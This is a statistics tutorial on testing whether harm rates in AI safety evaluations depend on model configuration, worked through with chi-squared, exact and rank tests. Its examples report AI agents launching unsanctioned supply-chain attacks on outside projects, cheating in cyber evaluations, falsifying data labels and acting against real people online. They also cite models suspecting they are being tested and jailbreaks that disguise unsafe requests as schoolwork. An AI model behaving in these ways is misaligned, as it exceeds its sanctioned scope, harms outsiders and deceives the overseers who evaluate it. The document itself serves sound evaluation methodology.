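# Statistical tests for whether AI safety evaluation outcomes depend on model configuration

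## The question, the data and the terms

A safety evaluation puts an AI system through a set of test situations and measures how often it does something harmful. This rate is more useful when compared with another, such as the rate for the same model under a different system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or for an earlier model from the same company. Two observed rates will rarely match exactly even if nothing has changed, because models' responses are partly random and any set of test situations is a sample of those an evaluator could have written. Statistical tests estimate how likely chance alone would be to produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. Most of these tests are old (the chi-squared test dates from 1900), and applying them to AI evaluations involves some complications, mostly because of how evaluators collect their data.

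On 28 September 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results on GPT-6 Astra, a new OpenAI model. The researchers had given Astra simulated hacking exercises with a named target. They recorded how often it instead tried, without being asked, to plant malicious code in an outside open-source project, which is called a supply-chain attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

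*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, the institute's technical report (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), describes 100 scenarios with five runs of each, but its text gives the two rates only as 29% and 6% of all samples, without totals. Sol's rate of 6.3% can't come from the full 500 runs, because 31 harmful runs would make 6.2% and 32 would make 6.4%. Some runs probably dropped out (one variant of the test has 49 where the design called for 50). A count of 31 out of 490 would fit, and so would 30 out of 475.

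The later *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports 32% of 300 runs for Astra and 7% of 500 for Sol. But these are different results, and their run totals can't be applied to the earlier percentages. For example, no whole number of runs out of 300 comes to 29.2%.

The missing totals matter because a difference between two percentages cannot be tested without them. Rates of 29.2% and 6.3% could come from 7 harmful runs out of 24 and 1 out of 16. With totals that small, two models that behave identically would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. With several hundred runs each, they would almost never do so. The design makes several hundred runs each likely for Astra and Sol, and the later investigation found a similar gap, so the missing totals are little reason to doubt that Astra's rate was higher.

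Models with similar rates are harder to rank. AISI also measured how often models cheat in its cyber evaluations, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs) and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no run count for Sol. A rate measured on 475 runs is typically off by a percentage point or two, so the 1.5-point gap could easily be noise. If Sol had a similar number of runs, these figures don't establish which model cheats more often.

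### Configurations, scenarios and runs

A configuration is one setting of whatever the evaluator wants to vary. Some configurations concern deployment: the system prompt, the temperature (how random the choice of each word is), the tools the model can use, or the scaffold (the software that gives the model its task and carries out its actions). The change can be as small as one sentence. When Souly and colleagues added "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions for Astra, complete attacks on ten of their scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

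A configuration can also be a whole working environment. In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) built 16 deployment configurations by varying the messages an AI agent gets from its supervisor, the behaviour of other agents and the contents of its long-term memory. They applied all 16 to the same 210 office-style tasks. Agents disclosed information without authorisation in 16.5% of cases when none of these three influences was set to push towards harm. The rate was 60.1% when two were set that way and 50.3% when all three were.

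Other configurations differ in training method, training data, or checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training). An evaluator might compare a model before and after safety training, or two copies fine-tuned on different data. Astra and Sol also count as two configurations in this sense, but they differ in so many ways that knowing which one was tested explains little about why their results differ.

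A scenario is one prompt or task environment, and a run is one attempt by the model at one scenario under one configuration. Each run gets a single label, harmful or not. One easy mistake is to count harmful actions instead of harmful runs. When AISI investigated an incident in which agents under test had acted against real people on the live internet, it catalogued 19 such actions, which came from 10 of 122 runs. A test of rates should use 10 out of 122, because an agent that has already gone off course is likely to take several harmful actions in a row, and the extra actions provide little information about how often agents go off course.

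An evaluator has to define precisely what counts as harmful before seeing the results, and keep to that definition. Järviniemi and colleagues, for example, tracked five stages of a supply-chain attack. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of its 200 runs and tried to deliver malicious code in 8%, and either figure could be reported as the harmful rate.

### A running example

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare three model configurations, which use system prompts A, B and C. She draws 60 scenarios from one pool, randomly assigns 20 to each configuration, and runs each scenario five times, for 100 runs per configuration.

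| Configuration | Harmful | Not harmful | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| B | 12 | 88 | 100 |
| C | 14 | 86 | 100 |
| All | 30 | 270 | 300 |

A table like this, with configurations as rows and outcomes as columns, is called a contingency table. The null hypothesis is independence, which means that the true rate of harm is the same under every configuration and the counts differ only by chance. The true rate is the rate the evaluator would get from an unlimited number of runs on an unlimited supply of similar scenarios.

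The p-value is the probability, if independence holds, of a table at least as uneven as the observed one. To estimate it, one could write the 300 outcomes on cards, 30 harmful and 270 not, shuffle them, deal 100 to each configuration, and note how uneven the result is. After many thousands of deals, the share at least as uneven as the observed harmful counts of 4, 12 and 14 approximates the p-value. This method treats all 300 runs as unrelated, but five repeats of one scenario may well be related. A small p-value means that chance would rarely produce such a table if independence held. The p-value is often misread as the probability that independence is true, but that probability also depends on how plausible independence was to begin with.

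An evaluator usually fixes a threshold in advance, most often 0.05, and rejects independence when the p-value falls below it. The threshold sets the false positive rate, which is how often the test finds a difference between configurations that behave alike. At 0.05, that is about one comparison in twenty, provided the test's assumptions hold. Power is the chance that the test detects a real difference. If the true rates under configurations A and C were 4% and 14%, a test comparing them with 100 unrelated runs each would have a power of roughly 70%, so it would have about a 30% chance of missing the difference.

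A confidence interval is often more informative than the p-value, because it gives a range of plausible sizes for the difference. The usual 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. For the difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ runs, the simplest version is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

The interval for C against A is 10 percentage points plus or minus 7.8, or 2.2 to 17.8. For C against B it is about −7 to 11, so the data are consistent with C being somewhat safer than B or clearly worse. Both intervals again assume that runs are unrelated, and they are too narrow if repeats of a scenario tend to agree.

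### Three ways to express a difference

The interval above is for the risk difference, which is one rate minus the other, or 14% − 4% = 10 percentage points. The risk ratio is one rate divided by the other, or 14/4 = 3.5. The odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's, where the odds are the number of harmful runs divided by the number of harmless ones. Here it is (14/86)/(4/96) ≈ 3.9.

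Odds are less intuitive than rates, but counting safe runs instead of harmful ones only inverts the odds ratio. The same switch changes the risk ratio from 3.5 to 0.90, which looks like hardly any effect. The most common regression models for yes-or-no outcomes also produce odds ratios.

Two sets of published counts show how far the measures can diverge. Gooding reports both in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, citing OpenAI's documentation for the model. In an earlier version of the AISI test, Astra attacked outsiders in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it. In a separate test by Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000.

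| Comparison | Harmful runs | Risk difference (points) | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, C against A | 14 of 100, 4 of 100 | 10.0 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Astra without and with the scope sentence (Souly and colleagues) | 26 of 50, 4 of 49 | 43.8 | 6.4 | 12.2 |
| Astra, internet unmentioned and prohibited (Gooding) | 60 of 499, 2 of 500 | 11.6 | 30 | 34 |
| Falsified labels, Sol against Astra (Gooding) | 36 of 100, 17 of 10,000 | 35.8 | 212 | 330 |

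When harm is rare under both configurations, odds are close to rates, so the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio. The two ratios differ more when harm is common under either configuration, and reading the 12.2 in the second row as "twelve times as often" is off by a factor of almost two. The measures can also rank results differently. The scope sentence had a much larger effect than the internet ban by risk difference but a much smaller one by risk ratio. Part of the reason is that Souly and colleagues tested the sentence on the ten scenarios that had most often provoked Astra in early testing, so the rate was high to begin with. A risk ratio is also unstable when its denominator is based on very few events. The ban's risk ratio of 30 is based on two attacks under the ban, and it would have been 60 with one attack or 20 with three.

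### Real, important and caused by the configuration

A small p-value is evidence that a difference is real, meaning that chance does not easily explain it, but it does not measure how much the difference matters. With 100,000 independent runs per configuration, harm rates of 1.0% and 1.1% would give a p-value of about 0.03. Whether 0.1 percentage points matters depends on how bad the harm is and how much the model will be used. At a million runs a day, it means a thousand extra incidents daily. A difference can also matter when the p-value is large. Comparing no harmful runs out of 20 with three out of 20 gives a p-value of about 0.23, which few people would call evidence of a difference. But if the harm were an attack on a hospital, it would be unreasonable to conclude that the second configuration is safe.

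A real difference can also be attributed to the wrong cause. Evaluators have an advantage over most social scientists because they can assign configurations as they like. In the running example, scenarios are assigned to prompts at random, so a batch of unusually provocative scenarios is no more likely to be assigned to C than to A, and the tests account for chance differences in that assignment. If only the prompts otherwise differ, a difference in rates beyond chance comes from the prompts. The scope-sentence experiment supports the same kind of conclusion because Souly and colleagues changed one line and kept the model and scenarios the same.

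The comparison of Astra with Sol is closer to an observed association than to an experiment, because neither model was made by changing a single ingredient of the other. Järviniemi and colleagues found that in 89% of runs Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% of runs for Sol. Astra may be more willing to attack outsiders, or it may more often have concluded that there were no outsiders to harm, and the two rates alone are not enough to tell which. Falling rates are hard to interpret for the same reason. In the same evaluation, attempts to deliver malicious code fell from 60% of runs for Anthropic's Mythos 5 to 0.3% for the later Mythos 5.1, a drop that would be statistically significant under any test. But the later Anthropic models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues do not confidently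 attribute the drop to better alignment.

### What decides the choice of test

The right test for a table depends first on how rare the outcome is. The most familiar tests rely on approximations that work when each configuration has enough harmful runs. The 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 is one harmful run out of 300, and the approximations can fail badly with counts that low.

It also matters whether the configurations share their scenarios. Luo and colleagues ran every configuration on the same 210 tasks, so they can compare two configurations task by task. This largely cancels out the effect of some tasks provoking far more harm than others. In the running example, each configuration has its own 20 scenarios, so the scenarios can't be paired across configurations.

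The remaining question, probably the easiest to overlook, is which observations are independent, meaning that the outcome of one gives no further information about the outcome of another. Five runs of one scenario often have the same outcome. In a comparison of training methods, a thousand evaluation runs of one model still come from a single training run, and training again with a different random seed might have produced a model that behaves differently. The running example has 100 runs per configuration but only 20 scenarios, and the four harmful runs under A could come from four scenarios or from one.

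## The chi-squared test and its condition on expected counts

For now, this report treats the 300 runs as unrelated, even though each scenario in the running example contributes five of them. The usual test for such a table is Karl Pearson's chi-squared test, which compares the observed counts with the counts expected if harm were independent of the prompt. It is an omnibus test, so a small p-value is evidence that the three prompts don't all have the same rate of harm, but it doesn't identify which prompts differ.

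### Expected counts and Pearson's statistic

If all three prompts have the same true rate, the best estimate of that rate is the total number of harmful runs divided by the total number of runs, which is 30/300, or 10%. A prompt with 100 runs should then produce, on average, 10 harmful runs and 90 harmless ones. These are the expected counts. The expected count for any cell is its row total times its column total, divided by the grand total. For the harmful runs here, that is 100 × 30 / 300 = 10.

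Pearson's statistic takes the gap between the observed count O and the expected count E in each cell, squares it, divides by E, and adds up the results:

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Dividing by E puts the gaps on a common scale. Prompt A has 6 fewer harmful runs than expected, so it has 6 more harmless ones. A gap of 6 is large when the expected count is 10 and small when it is 90, so the two cells contribute 36/10 = 3.6 and 36/90 = 0.4.

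| Configuration | Harmful (expected) | Not harmful (expected) | Contribution to X² | Adjusted residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 (10) | 96 (90) | 4.00 | −2.45 |
| B | 12 (10) | 88 (90) | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| C | 14 (10) | 86 (90) | 1.78 | 1.63 |
| All | 30 | 270 | 6.22 | |

The interpretation of X² = 6.22 depends on the table's degrees of freedom, which is the number of cells free to vary once the row and column totals are known. A table with r rows and c columns has (r − 1)(c − 1) degrees of freedom. This table has 2, because the harmful counts for A and B determine the other four cells. Under independence, X² is on average about equal to its degrees of freedom, so 6.22 is roughly three times the average. The p-value is the probability above 6.22 in the chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, which is e^(−6.22/2), or about 0.045. The evaluator therefore narrowly rejects independence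 at a threshold of 0.05.

Pearson's original version used the wrong number of degrees of freedom. He would have used 5 here, one fewer than the number of cells, and obtained a p-value of 0.29. Yates (1934), in *Contingency Tables Involving Small Numbers and the χ2 Test*, credits Ronald Fisher with the 1922 correction.

### Which configuration differs, and how strongly

The adjusted residuals in the last column help to locate the difference. Each one is the gap in the harmful cell divided by the standard deviation that the gap would have under independence:

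(O − E) / √( E × (1 − row total/N) × (1 − column total/N) )

where N is the grand total. For prompt A this is −6 / √(10 × 2/3 × 0.9) = −2.45. The same number comes out of an ordinary comparison of A's rate of 4% with the 13% rate of B and C combined, which is probably the easiest way to understand it. If independence holds, an adjusted residual behaves roughly like a standard normal variable and lies beyond ±1.96 about 5% of the time.

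Only A's residual is that large. So the significant result comes mostly from a prompt that is safer than the others, and there is little sign that B and C differ. An evaluator who saw only the p-value might have looked for a dangerous prompt. Checking three residuals makes it more likely that at least one will be large by chance, so the cutoff for each should be somewhat stricter than 1.96.

X² is a poor measure of how strong the relationship is, because it grows with the number of runs. With a hundred times as many runs and the same three rates, it would be 622. Cramér's V removes this dependence:

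V = √( X² / (N × m) )

where m is one less than the number of rows or the number of columns, whichever is smaller. V runs from 0 to 1, and here it is √(6.22/300) = 0.14. With only two outcomes, V² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the configuration accounts for, so knowing the prompt explains about 2% of it.

V can make rare harms look negligible. If harm rose tenfold, from 0.1% of runs to 1%, with equal numbers of runs under both configurations, V would be only 0.06. For safety work, the rates and a confidence interval for their difference are usually more useful.

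### The likelihood-ratio version

The G-test uses the same expected counts and the same degrees of freedom, but a different formula:

G = 2 × Σ O × ln(O/E)

The G-test compares how probable the observed outcomes are if each prompt has its own rate, equal to the rate observed, with how probable they are if all three prompts share a rate of 10%. In the running example, G is 7.08, so the outcomes are about 35 times as probable under the separate rates (e^(7.08/2) ≈ 35). Separate rates always fit at least as well as a shared one, so a ratio above 1 is not enough to show that the rates differ. Comparing G with the chi-squared distribution gives a p-value of 0.029.

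G has the advantage of splitting exactly into parts. Comparing A with B and C combined gives G = 6.91, comparing B with C gives 0.18, and the two add up to the total apart from rounding. Pearson's statistic doesn't generally split exactly. The two statistics nearly agree when counts are large, so a gap as wide as the one between their p-values here, 0.029 and 0.045, suggests that the counts are not very large.

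### Configurations with a natural order

Neither test makes any use of the order of the rows. If A, B and C were temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, or three successive checkpoints, an evaluator would probably care most about whether harm rises along the sequence. The Cochran-Armitage trend test is designed for this. It gives each configuration a score, here 0, 1 and 2, and multiplies each gap in the harmful column by its score:

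T = 0 × (−6) + 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10

Under independence, T has mean zero and variance p(1 − p) × (Σnt² − (Σnt)²/N), where p is the overall rate, n is the number of runs under a configuration and t is that configuration's score. Here the variance is 0.09 × (500 − 300) = 18. The test statistic is T²/18 = 5.56, which with 1 degree of freedom gives a p-value of 0.018.

The p-value of 0.018 is smaller than Pearson's 0.045 because the test is sensitive to only one kind of departure from independence. It also depends on the order of the prompts. Arranging the same counts as A, C, B gives p = 0.06, and B, A, C gives p = 0.64, so the evaluator must fix the order before seeing the results. The prompts in the real running example have no order, so using the 0.018 there would be illegitimate.

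A trend test can also miss a large effect that isn't a trend. If the three harmful counts were 5, 20 and 5, T would be zero, while Pearson's statistic would be 16.7 (p = 0.0002). Such patterns do occur, as in the Workerville study, where agents disclosed information more often under two harmful influences than under three. If a middle checkpoint could plausibly be the worst, it is safer to run the omnibus test as well.

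### Why the curve is only an approximation

The chi-squared distribution describes sums of squared normal variables. Counts are only approximately normal, because they are whole numbers and can't go below zero. With an expected count of 90, this hardly matters. With an expected count of 10, the observed count typically varies by about 3, so the gaps between possible values are small relative to the variation, and zero is far below the expected count. With an expected count of 1, the typical variation is also about 1. A normal curve describes this count badly because it can fall only one below its expected value but can rise several above it.

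Yates showed the size of the error with coin tosses. In ten tosses of a fair coin, the expected number of heads is 5 and the chance of 8 or more is 5.5%, but the uncorrected curve gives 2.9%. He then took 20 trials with a one-in-four chance of success, which also has an expected count of 5. The chance of 9 or more successes is 4.1%, but the curve gives 1.9%, an underestimate by more than half. The curve also gives 1.9% for the chance of at most one success, which is much closer to the true value of 2.4%. Most safety tables are skewed in this way because harmful runs are usually the minority.

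The jumps between possible values of X² also make the test's false positive rate sensitive to the total number of harmful runs. If two configurations have 16 runs each and 14 harmful runs in all, the expected harmful count is 7 for both. A split of 9 to 5 gives X² = 2.03 and a split of 10 to 4 gives 4.57, with no possible value in between. The cutoff for a p-value of 0.05 with 1 degree of freedom is 3.84, so the test rejects independence when the split is 10 to 4 or more uneven. With 14 harmful runs in total, two identical configurations would produce such a split 7.3% of the time. Kroonenberg and Verbeek (2018) calculated this false positive rate in *The Tale of Cochran's Rule*, along with the rates for totals of 15 harmful runs (3.2%) and 13 (2.9%). Relabelling a single run can therefore more than halve the false positive rate.

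The G-test is often less accurate than Pearson's test when expected counts are small. Suppose two configurations have 100 runs each, with no harmful runs under one and six under the other. The expected harmful count is 3 for each. Randomly splitting the 200 outcomes between the configurations, 100 to each, would put all six harmful ones under the same configuration 2.9% of the time. Pearson's test gives a p-value of 1.3%, and the G-test gives 0.35%.

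The size of these errors depends on the expected counts, but people often check the observed counts by mistake. Prompt A had only 4 harmful runs, but its expected count is 10. Astra made only 2 attacks under the internet ban, but the expected count is about 31 both with and without the ban. In Apollo Research's test of falsified labels, the observed counts are high enough to seem safe, but one expected count is very low. Sol had 36 harmful runs and Astra had 17, but Astra had a hundred times as many runs in total, so the overall rate is only 0.5% and the expected count for Sol's 100 runs is about 0.5. Any reasonable test would detect a difference this large, but the p-value from the chi-squared curve would be meaningless.

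### The rule of five

The usual advice is to trust the chi-squared curve only if every expected count is at least 5. Yates described this rule as already customary in 1934, though people often attribute it to the statistician William Cochran. Cochran discussed minimum expected counts in *The χ2 Test of Goodness of Fit* (1952), and in 1954 he proposed a looser rule for tables with more than 1 degree of freedom. It allows expected counts as low as 1 if relatively few, say one in five, are below 5. His separate advice for two-by-two tables also depended on the total number of observations.

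Cochran considered the approximation acceptable if the exact p-value was between 0.04 and 0.06 when the chi-squared curve gave 0.05, and between 0.007 and 0.015 when the curve gave 0.01. But Kroonenberg and Verbeek point out that he gave no basis for his rule on expected counts. Textbooks have repeated the rule ever since, though Navarro and Foxcroft describe the figures in their textbook as rough guidelines.

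Kroonenberg and Verbeek used a modern computer to check the rule by brute force. They examined 1.3 million sets of row and column totals that satisfy Cochran's looser condition. For each set, they listed every table with those totals and calculated how often X² would exceed the 0.05 cutoff under independence. They treated two-by-two tables separately.

| Size of table | True false positive rate at a nominal 5% (Kroonenberg and Verbeek) |
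|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | Between 3% and 7% only if the smallest expected count is about 15 or more; roughly within 4% to 6% only from about 45 to 50 |
| 2 × 3 | Almost always between 3% and 7%, but often outside Cochran's 4% to 6% |
| 2 × 4 and 2 × 5 | Within Cochran's 4% to 6% |
| 3 × 3 | Closer to 5% still |

The strict rule of five is too lax for comparing two configurations and needlessly strict for somewhat larger tables. Cochran's looser rule works well for those larger tables but is too lax for two-by-three tables. Kroonenberg and Verbeek recommend an exact test for all two-by-three tables. Yates had found good agreement with the chi-squared curve for a table of that size, but he worked through only one by hand.

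The running example is a two-by-three table with equal row totals, which has a known weakness. When the row totals are equal, many different tables have the same X², so X² can take only a few values, with large gaps between them. Here the possible values near the 5% cutoff of 5.99 are 5.56, 6.00 and 6.22. Because 6.00 is just above the cutoff, the test's actual false positive rate for these totals is 6.0%, even though every expected count is at least 10. The exact p-value for the observed table is 0.051, compared with 0.045 from the chi-squared curve. Another common version of the exact test, which ranks tables by their probability instead of by X², gives 0.034.

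Kroonenberg and Verbeek give a more extreme example, in which twelve patients received one of two operations or none, and the expected counts were all 3 or less. The chi-squared curve gives p = 0.0498, while the exact test gives p = 0.12. Kroonenberg and Verbeek suggest making group sizes slightly unequal to reduce the problem, which takes an evaluator almost no extra effort.

These figures may not apply exactly to safety evaluations, because they hold both sets of totals fixed, as in the card-dealing version of the test. An evaluator fixes the number of runs under each configuration, but the total number of harmful runs would vary by chance over repeated experiments. The high and low false positive rates for different totals would then partly average out. Statisticians still disagree about which calculation is right. Kroonenberg and Verbeek prefer fixed totals, but they add that an exact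 test is rarely necessary when the totals aren't fixed. I don't think the choice matters much for the running example, because p-values of 0.029, 0.034, 0.045 and 0.051 all amount to the same borderline evidence. It matters more that the evaluator picks the test before seeing the counts.

When every configuration has the same number of runs, as in many evaluations, Cochran's looser rule is no easier to meet than the strict one. The expected harmful counts are all equal, so if one falls below 5 they all do, and they make up half the cells in the table, which is more than Cochran's rule allows. Both versions of the rule therefore require an average of at least five harmful runs per configuration, or 15 harmful runs in total for three configurations and 80 for 16.

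That condition is probably too strict when there are many configurations. For example, if ten configurations have equal numbers of runs and 30 runs are harmful in all, each expected harmful count is 3. If harm is rare, X² under independence has a mean of 9 and a variance of 17.4, while the chi-squared distribution with 9 degrees of freedom has the same mean and a variance of 18. This close match doesn't guarantee that the upper tail is right, but it suggests that the approximation hasn't broken down.

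### How safety studies use the test

Few safety papers apply statistical tests to the rates they report. Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success rates*, reviewed 40 papers on language model safety and found that four used statistical methods. Two of those four used them for something other than comparing attack success rates.

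Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) applied the chi-squared test relatively carefully in *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*. They used court judgments to write 5,747 requests for help with crimes, 2,842 set in China and 2,905 in the United States, and recorded whether models gave the help. They used Pearson's test throughout, with Yates's correction for two-by-two tables, and reported that every expected count was above five. This is easy to believe because GPT-4o gave safe responses to about 57% of the requests in each country, so neither outcome was rare.

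It is less clear whether the runs were independent, and the answer differs between comparisons. To test the effect of the user's identity, Wang and colleagues added phrases such as "As a woman" to the same requests. The gender test for the Chinese requests has 5,684 runs because each of the 2,842 requests appears twice. If the model helps with one version of a request, it will often help with the other, so the two groups of runs are not independent. In a comparison like this, the ordinary test usually overestimates the variation due to chance and so tends to miss real differences. The non-significant gender results (p = 0.19 for GPT-4o and 0.07 for DeepSeek-R1) are therefore weak evidence that gender makes no difference. This problem casts less doubt on the significant results for race in the United States, such as a chi-squared of 20.6 for GPT-4o.

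Their comparisons between kinds of crime use different requests in each group, which is closer to what the test assumes. In the Chinese setting, GPT-4o gave safe responses more often for violent crimes than for non-violent ones, with a chi-squared of 25.1 and a difference of 8 to 18 percentage points. But some of the groups overlap. The comparison of property crimes with crimes against society in the United States has 3,384 runs from only 2,905 requests, so at least 479 requests must be in both groups, probably because one case can involve several offences. This overlap makes the two rates more similar.

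The same study shows that a large X² does not by itself indicate a strong association. When Wang and colleagues varied the user's occupation across 44 jobs in the Chinese setting, GPT-4o's 125,048 runs gave an X² of 246 with 43 degrees of freedom. Cramér's V for that table is only 0.04, less than half the 0.09 for violent against non-violent crimes. To investigate the differences, they used a regression to relate safety to each occupation's prestige, which is similar to a trend test, and found that models gave unlawful help more often to users in lower-prestige jobs.

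Charles, Curry and Charles (2025), in *Mitigating Trojanized Prompt Chains in Educational LLM Use Cases*, provide an example where the test meets the condition on expected counts but still gives little information. They disguised unsafe requests as schoolwork, either a literary exercise or a confused child's questions, and tried both disguises on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Across 500 trials at three levels of risk, they found no significant difference between the four combinations of model and disguise (chi-squared 0.45, 3 degrees of freedom, p = 0.93). The harmful counts below are calculated from the percentages they report, and only the test in the last column is theirs.

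| Configuration | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, literary | 14 of 32 | 9 of 45 | 0 of 51 | 23 of 128 |
| GPT-3.5, child | 20 of 44 | 5 of 37 | 0 of 49 | 25 of 130 |
| GPT-4, literary | 22 of 35 | 2 of 34 | 0 of 50 | 24 of 119 |
| GPT-4, child | 15 of 43 | 6 of 34 | 0 of 46 | 21 of 123 |
| Chi-squared (p) | 6.21 (0.10) | 3.40 (0.33) | undefined | 0.45 (0.93) |

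The smallest expected count in the combined table is 22, so the approximation is fine, but combining the risk levels obscures differences between configurations. The 196 low-risk trials produced no harm under any configuration, so they don't help show which configuration is worse, and including them dilutes the differences at other risk levels. (They can't be tested alone, because their expected harmful count is zero and the formula would divide zero by zero.) Combining the levels also largely cancels differences that run in opposite directions. GPT-4 with the literary disguise, for example, had the highest rate of harm on high-risk prompts, 63%, and the lowest on medium-risk prompts, 6%.

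The high-risk trials alone give p = 0.10, which is weak evidence of a difference but much lower than 0.93. The adjusted residual for GPT-4 with the literary disguise is 2.3, the largest of the four. According to a figure caption in the paper, GPT-4's elevated rate appears especially with the child disguise, but the paper's counts show the opposite.

The medium-risk trials also show how arbitrary the cutoffs are. Their expected harmful counts are 6.6, 5.4, 4.99 and 4.99. Because two of the eight cells are below 5, the table fails both the strict rule and Cochran's looser one. But those cells fall short by only about a hundredth of a run, which is too little to justify discarding the test.

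Charles and colleagues don't report how many different prompts the 500 trials used, and they pooled two temperature settings. If the trials were many repeats of a few prompts, they would be correlated, and even the 0.10 could overstate the evidence.

### When harm has grades

Some judges score how harmful a response is instead of labelling it harmful or not. Machado and colleagues gave 520 harmful requests to seven models under different prompt settings, and used a judge model to score the responses from 1 (extremely harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). They compared settings with the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the responses from two configurations by score and checks whether one configuration's responses tend to rank higher. The test doesn't assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as big as the step from 4 to 5. The Kruskal-Wallis test is the equivalent for three or more configurations.

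A rank test can detect a shift from mildly to extremely harmful responses, which disappears when an evaluator reduces the scores to yes or no. But it isn't always more sensitive than Pearson's test. In one of Machado and colleagues' comparisons, which attacked Llama 2 with disguised requests, a system prompt asking for harmless behaviour reduced the share of harmful responses (a score of 3 or more) from 31.2% to 22.1%. Their rank test gave p = 0.01, while Pearson's test on the counts, 162 and 115 out of 520, gives about 0.001. A likely reason is that the prompt mostly moved responses across the line between harmless and harmful, and other differences in score only added noise. If severity matters for the decision, the evaluator should plan a rank test from the start. Otherwise, the yes-or-no comparison is easier to interpret.

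The Mann-Whitney test also assumes that the two sets of responses are independent, but both settings received the same 520 requests. A test that compared the two scores for each request would have suited the data better.

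## Tests for rare behaviours and small samples

The rule of five is hard to satisfy when harm is rare or when a single run takes hours. Suppose an evaluator makes 20 independent runs under each of two configurations, and none are harmful under the first but four are under the second. The expected number of harmful runs is only 2 for each configuration. The standard tests give p-values from 0.035 to 0.114 for these counts, so whether the difference is significant at 0.05 depends on which test the evaluator uses.

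### Fisher's exact test and its approximations

Pearson's statistic for this table is 2²/2 + 2²/2 + 2²/18 + 2²/18 = 4.44, which gives p = 0.035. A variant by Egon Pearson, Karl's son, multiplies the statistic by (N − 1)/N. Here that is 39/40, so the statistic falls to 4.33 and p rises to 0.037. The factor comes from the card-dealing version of the test. If K of the N cards are harmful and the configurations receive n₁ and n₂ cards, the number of harmful cards that either one receives has variance

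n₁n₂K(N − K) / (N²(N − 1))

and Karl Pearson's formula in effect has N where this one has N − 1. Busing, Weaver and Dubois (2016), in *2 × 2 Tables*, consider the N − 1 version theoretically sounder and more accurate. The two versions differ noticeably only in small samples.

Yates's correction makes a much bigger difference. Counts are whole numbers, so Yates treated an observed count of 4 as covering everything from 3.5 upwards. The correction therefore moves each observed count half a unit towards its expected count before squaring the difference between them. The differences shrink from 2 to 1.5, the statistic falls to 2.5, and p becomes 0.114.

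Yates wanted to approximate Fisher's exact test, which was laborious by hand. Fisher's test holds the total at four harmful outcomes and calculates, by counting instead of from a curve, how often chance alone would split them at least this unevenly between the two configurations. There are C(40, 4) = 91,390 ways to choose which 4 of the 40 runs are harmful, and C(20, k) × C(20, 4 − k) of them put k harmful runs under the first configuration. Dividing the second count by the first gives the probability of each k, and these probabilities form the hypergeometric distribution.

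| Harmful runs (first, second) | Ways | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 4 | 4,845 | 5.3% |
| 1, 3 | 22,800 | 24.9% |
| 2, 2 | 36,100 | 39.5% |
| 3, 1 | 22,800 | 24.9% |
| 4, 0 | 4,845 | 5.3% |

The two-sided p-value is the sum of the probabilities of every split no more probable than the observed one. Here those splits are the top and bottom rows, which sum to 0.106. Yates's correction gives a decent approximation, 0.114, but software now computes Fisher's value instantly. In *Tests for 2 x 2 Tables in Clinical Trials*, Hasselblad and Lokhnygina (2007) compared five tests and judged Yates's correction always inferior to Fisher's test. They also found Fisher's test so conservative that they advised looking for alternatives.

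A conservative test has a false positive rate below the threshold that the evaluator chose. The table above shows why Fisher's test is conservative in small samples. With four harmful runs in total, the most uneven split possible has a p-value of 0.106, so the test cannot reject independence at 0.05. With five in total, a split of 0 and 5 gives 0.047 and every other split gives more than 0.3. Because the possible p-values are so far apart, the test's false positive rate is usually well below 5%. If the true rate of harm is 10% under both configurations, Fisher's test rejects independence in only about 1.2% of experiments of this size, and Pearson's uncorrected test in about 3.9%.

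Fisher's exact test is conservative, so it is less likely than Pearson's chi-squared test to detect a real difference. Suppose each configuration is run 20 times, and the first never causes harm while the second has a 20% chance of causing harm in each run. At the 5% significance level, Fisher's test detects the difference only if at least five runs are harmful, which has a 37% chance of happening. Pearson's test detects it if at least four are harmful, which has a 59% chance.

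### Tests that leave the total free

Fisher's test fixes both the number of runs per configuration and the overall totals of harmful and harmless runs, whereas Barnard's test fixes only the number of runs per configuration, which is all the evaluator fixed. There are then 441 possible tables (21 possible counts for each configuration), and their probabilities depend on the true rate that the configurations share under independence. That rate is unknown, so the test considers every possible rate. For each one, it sums the probabilities of all tables with an X² of at least 4.44, and the p-value is the largest sum. The sum is 0.034 at a true rate of 10%, but the p-value is 0.039 because the sum peaks at a rate of 50%, even though that rate is hardly plausible after 4 harmful runs out of 40. Some versions of the test search only the rates that fit the data and add a small penalty to the p-value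 for leaving out the rest.

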